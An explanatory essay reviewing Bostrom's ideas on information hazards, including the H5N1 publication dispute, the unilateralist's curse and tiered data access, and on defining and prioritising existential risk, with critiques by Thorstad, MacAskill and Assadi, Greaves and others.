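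The paper classifies artificial intelligence inconsistently. Its summary table lists "artificial intelligence hazard" under information systems, but in the text Bostrom excludes AI hazards from that category, except in special cases such as a computer virus that infects an AI's operating system. He reasons that a human brain is also an information system in some sense, and that a category covering every risk from intelligence would not be very illuminating. He treats advanced AI mainly as a development hazard, and describes an AI with reasoning powers beyond those of humans as an existential risk.

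### Whether to keep secrets

Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing. Society may invest too little in knowledge even after allowing for the harm it does. When a response is necessary, it need not involve censorship. A funder can spend less on a line of research. If the danger comes from partial information, releasing more of it may help, and if it comes from distraction or bias, presenting the information in a different format may help.

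Bostrom is wary of secrecy, partly because restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued in a 1989 essay that insiders unsurprisingly consider publication dangerous, because access to secrets gives them status and power. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, a forum post about the essay, sets out the rest of Kantrowitz's case. People on secret projects lose contact with outside experts, so they tend to settle technical disputes by internal politics, and without outside scrutiny, waste and corruption grow. Secrecy can still work in a short emergency, while people keep the habits they learned while working openly, which would explain the success of the Manhattan Project.

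The post also points out that Kantrowitz gives few examples, and that private companies routinely develop successful products in secret. A commenter adds that the US National Security Agency has worked in secret for decades without obvious decline, and probably discovered an important code-breaking technique years before academics did. Secrecy clearly has drawbacks, but the evidence that they keep growing until they outweigh the benefits is much weaker.

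Bostrom ends with two opposed conclusions and doesn't choose between them. One is that universities should give up their unconditional devotion to truth and consider which fields to promote, leave alone or even impede. On this view, outsiders should help decide, because scholars are biased in favour of their own subjects. The other is that free inquiry has done so much good, and attempts to control it are so dangerous, that people should stay committed to it even though some truths do harm.

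He adds that perhaps the best argument for uncompromising openness is itself based on an information hazard. Norms of truth-seeking and honest reporting depend on people expecting one another to follow them, and every convenient exception weakens that expectation. This makes it harder to reject openness because of a single alarming case, since one exception encourages others. By the same reasoning, a paper that catalogues harmful truths could somewhat weaken these norms.

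### The bird flu papers

A test came almost at once, when two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to model human influenza. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person.

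In late 2011 the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the two papers. Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* remove certain details before publishing. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board voted to recommend publishing both papers in full, unanimously for one and 12 to 6 for the other.

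The board had come to think the work was less dangerous than it first seemed. *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) reports that one member, Ken Berns, gave the further reason that there was no good international system for sending the missing details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. Those people included health officials monitoring wild strains, who could use the mutations as warning signs.

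In Bostrom's terms, removing the details would have reduced only the data hazard. Fouchier had already announced his result at a conference and, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (2014), called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". People therefore already knew that the experiment was possible, and the dispute over publication brought it worldwide attention.

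Withholding data can also delay the discovery that there is little to fear. In 2013 researchers reported finding a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize, and they kept its genetic sequence out of public databases. Other laboratories eventually examined the bacterium and found that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues use the case to argue against treating disclosure as a simple choice between openness and secrecy. They recommend releasing information in whatever way most favors defenders over attackers.

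### When any one person can publish

Often several people hold the same information and any of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such information will come out too often, even if everyone involved cares only about the common good.

In their model, each of N people estimates the value of publishing, with some random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. Suppose publication would in fact be harmful, and let p be the probability that one person mistakenly thinks it beneficial. The probability that at least one of them publishes is

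1 − (1 − p)^N

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the probability p that any one person publishes is about 16%. The probability that someone publishes rises to 58% with five people and 82% with ten. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, and that person is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group. The model assumes independent errors, so the effect should be weaker among colleagues who share the same evidence and assumptions.

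Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They could discuss the matter first, though this may spread the information. They could also demand a higher estimated value before acting, or defer to a majority vote, imagining the vote if they cannot hold one. In 1974 American microbiologists did something similar when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety.

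One objection to this rule is that it would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, since most of the others with access presumably opposed a leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders, and that people may remember leaks that turned out well more readily than other leaks. The first reply is seriously incomplete, because the result now depends on who gets a vote, and they don't settle who should.

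The curse also works in reverse. If any one person can block publication, the most pessimistic person decides and too little comes out.

### Publishing in tiers

Both problems arose with a paper that *Science* published in October 2025. Researchers at Microsoft and their partners had found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that DNA companies' safety screening failed to recognize them. They worked with the companies to improve the screening before disclosing the problem. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team sorted the remaining sensitive data and code into tiers by hazard and gave it to a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and intended use. An expert committee reviews each request, and those it approves sign a usage agreement. Microsoft believes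 this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

The arrangement gives people with a good reason to have the details a way to get them, which Berns said was missing in 2012. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep it running, which few university laboratories could afford. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes that governments and funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data that AI might make easier to misuse, and keep almost all other data open.

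The reverse form of the curse can affect papers before publication. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience said that the most cautious reviewers can have outsized influence, because authors keep removing information until every reviewer is satisfied. This supports the complaint that talk of information hazards encourages secrecy. The American Society for Microbiology's experience is more reassuring. After the bird flu dispute, the society set up a committee to examine risky papers, and Michael Imperiale told the workshop that it had asked for changes but had not rejected a paper on safety or security grounds.

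Another complaint is that the concept is too broad to guide decisions. Because most information could conceivably be misused, RAND's framework narrows Bostrom's definition to information that, with little or no modification, could seriously threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. RAND also notes that the existing literature lacks guidance on when or how researchers should disclose such information. Its framework therefore scores each project for the probability and impact of misuse, with results that range from unrestricted publication to stopping the work.

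A scoring system makes reviewers' judgments easier to compare, but it cannot make them accurate. Diggans found that reviewers' opinions varied widely and depended on their own tolerance for risk, and nobody could settle the disagreement by making the redesigned proteins and testing whether they worked as weapons.

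## Defining existential risk and arguing for its priority

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argues that losing humanity's whole future would be far worse than any other disaster. He concludes that preventing this loss should be the dominant concern of anyone acting for the good of humankind as a whole.

### Four ways to lose the future

Bostrom describes a risk by its scope, severity and probability. Scope ranges from one person to all or nearly all future generations. Severity ranges from barely noticeable to "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. An existential risk combines crushing severity with the widest scope. The world wars were crushing for tens of millions of people but barely show on a graph of world population. Probability affects how serious a risk is, but not whether it is existential.

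He then sorts existential risks into four classes by whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity. Technological maturity means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | A pandemic kills everyone |
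| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable world regime blocks new technology |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irreversibly flawed | Machines without consciousness replace people |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them for good | Hostile extraterrestrials attack |

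"Humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent life, so our species could evolve into something different without humanity going extinct. Bostrom defines extinction and stagnation in purely descriptive terms, but flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a value judgment, because calling a future dismally flawed requires some view of what a good one would contain.

Listing stagnation beside extinction is still a moral choice. Bostrom would count a peaceful world that lived well with roughly today's technology until the Earth became uninhabitable as an existential catastrophe, because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call this outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and object that it rests on an unrepresentative moral worldview. They propose studying the ethics of extinction separately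 from the ethics of different kinds of future society. This seems sensible, since many people who want to prevent extinction do not want to colonize space.

### The argument from numbers

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit considered the difference between the two wars much greater, because only the second would prevent all future human history.

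Bostrom puts numbers on this. He assumes that lives usually have positive value and that value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or on whether the person already exists. If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, the future holds 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, is then worth

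10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

or a hundred million.

His second calculation allows for space colonization and minds that run on computers, which raises the total to at least 10^52 lives. Bostrom gives this figure only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10^50 expected lives. Cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20, should then be worth 10^30 expected lives, but he describes it as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10^20. The published figure is too low by a factor of ten billion, so the mistake doesn't weaken his conclusion.

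A more serious worry is that this form of argument could justify almost anything. If a 10^-20 change in probability can outweigh saving a billion people, then any project with a large enough imagined payoff can outweigh any ordinary good. Bostrom concedes in a note that extremely small chances raise important unresolved issues, but sets them aside. The objection is strongest against the second calculation. It is much weaker if people can reduce the risk by a realistic amount, and *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post, defends the case for prevention without relying on tiny probabilities. Cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save, in expectation, about eight million people alive today, without counting future generations.

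That calculation also matters to people who reject Bostrom's view of future lives. On a "person-affecting" view, roughly, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Extinction is still terrible on this view because it kills everyone alive, but Parfit's second war, which kills everyone, is worse than his first mainly because it kills the last 1%. Some other views give so much weight to preventing suffering that it is unclear whether early extinction would be bad at all.

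Bostrom offers several reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on adding up lives. One comes from the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the human future as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Bostrom also suggests that each generation may have a duty to pass on what it inherited. These are good reasons to care about survival, but they don't show that it matters a hundred million times more than other goals.

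The assumption that value adds up may be less important than it looks. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, examine theories that reject it, such as the view that only average well-being matters. Suppose there is a very large background population that our choices cannot affect, of M lives with average well-being a. Adding n lives with well-being w changes the overall average by

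n(w − a) / (M + n)

When M is much larger than n, doubling n almost doubles the change, so the size of the future population matters after all. But if the future lives are worse than the background average, adding them makes things worse.

### Whether safety would last

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts most of these ethical assumptions for the sake of argument but disputes the size of the benefit. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), he points out that Bostrom's 10^16 lives require humanity to survive for ten million centuries. If the risk is the same in every century, it can be no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6) for humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long. That is about a hundred thousand times lower than the 19% that the Oxford survey reported for this century. A minuscule cut in the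 total risk may therefore require an enormous cut in the risk per century.

His second paper, *High risk, low reward*, uses a simple model. Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the constant risk of extinction per century. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future after this century is worth 4v. Surviving this century would also secure its own value, v, so 5v is at stake, and removing the 20% risk of losing it is worth v. At a risk of 1%, the future after this century is worth 99v, so 100v is at stake, and removing the risk is again worth v. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove but also shortens the expected future, so in this model, making the current century perfectly safe is never worth more than one extra century.

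Reducing one risk can also be worth much less when other risks remain. Thorstad reworks a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending 250 billion dollars to reduce biological risk by 1%. One of their models put the cost at 18 to 50 dollars per year of life saved. If humanity faces a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to 7,100 to 20,000 dollars, because something else will probably kill the people the programme saves. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises to 35,000 to 100,000 dollars. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about 100 dollars. However, if the total risk is 1% per century, the original 18 to 50 dollars is about right for a programme with permanent effects.

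*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model in which a greater danger of extinction makes people discount the future more heavily, and so reduces their incentive to make long-term investments, including those that would prevent extinction. The paper uses this to explain why prevention is neglected, and recommends institutions that would make societies more farsighted.

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk may not stay constant. Humanity might be passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk becomes very low. Bostrom had already given reasons to expect this in his 2013 paper. Self-sustaining space colonies would survive a disaster on one planet, a mature civilization would have few dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advisers could help it foresee threats.

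Suppose existential risk is 20% this century and one in a million in every later century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is then worth about 20,000 centuries of human life. If the risk instead stays at 20% in every later century, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. Even someone who gives the low-risk future only a 1% chance should value the cut at about 200 centuries. The blog post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* similarly argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires the odds of lasting safety to be close to zero.

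Thorstad also doubts that future populations will be as large as resources allow, since birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer. In a forum discussion, *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt replies that low fertility is unlikely to last, because natural selection will favour people who have more children. He adds that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and that no group clearly opposes this.

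Thorstad is right that Bostrom's multiplication is incomplete without a reason to expect lasting safety. But Thorstad gets his own low figures only by assuming that such safety will almost certainly never come, and the model doesn't justify that much confidence.

### Maxipok and its critics

Bostrom derives a rule of thumb from the argument about numbers, which he calls maxipok. It says to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This differs from the better-known maximin rule, which is to choose the action with the best worst case. Humanity can never rule out existential catastrophe, since vacuum decay could begin in a distant galaxy, so every action has the same worst case. Following maximin would therefore mean choosing whatever action is best if catastrophe is coming, which Bostrom says would be to start partying.

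MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that maxipok can recommend the wrong action even to someone who cares mainly about the distant future. In their example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk but permanently make civilization 5% less valuable, because it would be more authoritarian and less diverse. If a good future is worth 100, the two choices compare as follows:

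| Choice | Chance of survival | Value of the future if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 100 | 99 |
| World government | 100% | 95 | 95 |

Maxipok favours the world government because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. The world government would be the better choice if the extinction risk were above 5%.

Maxipok would be safe to follow if nearly all likely futures were either excellent or almost worthless. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide in roughly this way, and has suggested that many fairly good civilizations would gradually approach the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, partly because a dictator who ruled forever might never discover what is good, or might not care. Different groups might also settle different parts of space.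 If those controlling 30% of space's resources used them superbly and everyone else wasted theirs, the future would achieve 30% of its potential.

They also think that decisions in this century could have permanent effects without causing or preventing an existential catastrophe. For example, advanced AI might enforce a constitution indefinitely, and whoever first settles a star system might be able to hold it against any attacker. They therefore recommend work on the rights of digital minds, the governance of space and the distribution of power, as well as on existential risk.

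Readers of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, raised several objections. One pointed out that a rule of thumb cannot be false, only worse for the people who follow it than some other rule, and that a single counterexample doesn't show that. Another suggested that rival governments would find it much easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values to make permanent. A third argued that if space is divided among a vast number of groups, their differences will average out, leaving little to influence except whether humanity survives long enough to settle it.

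The first objection is fair to Bostrom, who calls maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. But he also says reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration, and the world-government example is a good reason to check how a safety measure would affect the futures in which humanity survives.

### Keeping options open

Bostrom also gives an argument for avoiding existential catastrophe that doesn't depend on estimating how many people will live. Because we may be confused about what is valuable, he argues, it makes sense to preserve humanity's ability to learn more and change course, which an existential catastrophe would destroy. The argument is strongest if future people are likely to use their options well, and weaker for anyone who expects them to create immense suffering.

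Bostrom thinks humanity should keep its options open while seeking a safe route to technological maturity, even if the route is temporarily less stable. He compares humanity to a rocket in midair. Burning less fuel might let it hover for longer, but it would eventually crash, so it should burn more to escape the Earth's gravity.

Bostrom imagines an easily made weapon against which there is no defence. Controlling it could require worldwide surveillance or strict limits on dangerous knowledge, and he acknowledges that such powers could lead to permanent tyranny. He also warns that governments could exploit speculative risks to excuse aggression or restrict civil liberties, and that this could increase existential risk overall.

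Critics think this danger is built into the approach. Cremer and Kemp warn that it is vulnerable to misuse and has led researchers to advocate dangerous countermeasures. The philosopher Émile Torres's forum essay *Is existential risk a useless category* raises the possibility that the concept itself is dangerous. One reason to worry is that if a 10^-8 reduction in risk is worth 10^8 lives, Bostrom's arithmetic, taken alone, would also support killing 99 million people to achieve it. Bostrom does not endorse this and says there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe, but he does not explain when those ends should override a benefit that large.

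### Defining catastrophe by expected value

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) test three definitions of existential catastrophe. The simplest is the end of our descendants' existence. Bostrom's also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. The third, their own, is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

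"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" (2015) first gives an example in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to make escape impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano kills everyone. Under the simplest definition, which covers only extinction, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, although the takeover did most of the damage. Under Bostrom's definition, which also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, the takeover is correctly counted as the catastrophe.

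In the second example, humanity has a slight chance of escape, and Bostrom's definition does not make clear whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe. It seems to be one, because people should try to avoid it for the same reasons as any other. But if humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent.

Using expected value avoids this problem. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth 0, and the chance of escape is 5%.

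| Event | Expected value before | Expected value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regime takes over | 100 | 5 | −95 |
| Humanity escapes | 5 | 100 | +95 |
| Escape becomes impossible | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The takeover is an existential catastrophe whatever happens next. If escape becomes impossible, that is a second existential catastrophe, because it destroys all the remaining value. The definition measures each loss as a fraction of the value that was left, so the same term covers a loss of 95 and a loss of 5, though this may seem odd.

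Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an *existential eucatastrophe* as an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before. The word "eucatastrophe" comes from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The origin of life may have been an existential eucatastrophe. *Existential hope* is the chance of such an event. For everyday use, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what the speaker means, because everyone understands it and "existential risk" is jargon.

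In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) questions how separate hope and risk are. Suppose the future would be worth 100 if humanity settles space and 10 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The expected value is 55, so success would add 45 and failure would subtract 45. Anything that makes success more likely both increases hope and reduces risk. Hope and risk are easier to distinguish when one outcome is already almost certain, because the possible gain and loss then differ greatly in size. If the chance of success were 95%, success would add only 4.5, while failure would subtract 85.5.

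Greaves's main concern is which probabilities to use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind, but if the laws of physics fix everything in advance, the actual future always has a probability of 1 and no event can change the expected value. Greaves considers using the chances from less fundamental theories, such as a fair coin's 50% chance of landing heads, but it is unclear which theory to use.

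The alternative is to use probabilities based on the available evidence, but evidence can change without the future changing. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and people still reasonably hope to overthrow it. When they discover the truth, their estimate of the future's value collapses, although the catastrophe happened earlier. Extinction causes the opposite problem, because the catastrophe happens but nobody is left to revise an estimate. Greaves tentatively favors asking how much an event would causally change the future. Discovering that the dictatorship is permanent does not make it permanent, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

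In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord later defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves examines what "potential" could mean. If it means the best future that is still possible, then a dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape destroys no potential, because that future remains possible. If it means how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, the definition again excludes dictatorships, which are disasters precisely because people will not act that way. The remaining reading is that potential means expected value, which makes the definition essentially equivalent to the one Ord proposed with Cotton-Barratt in 2015. However, Ord also intends the loss to be permanent, so a takeover from which humanity might escape remains a difficult case.
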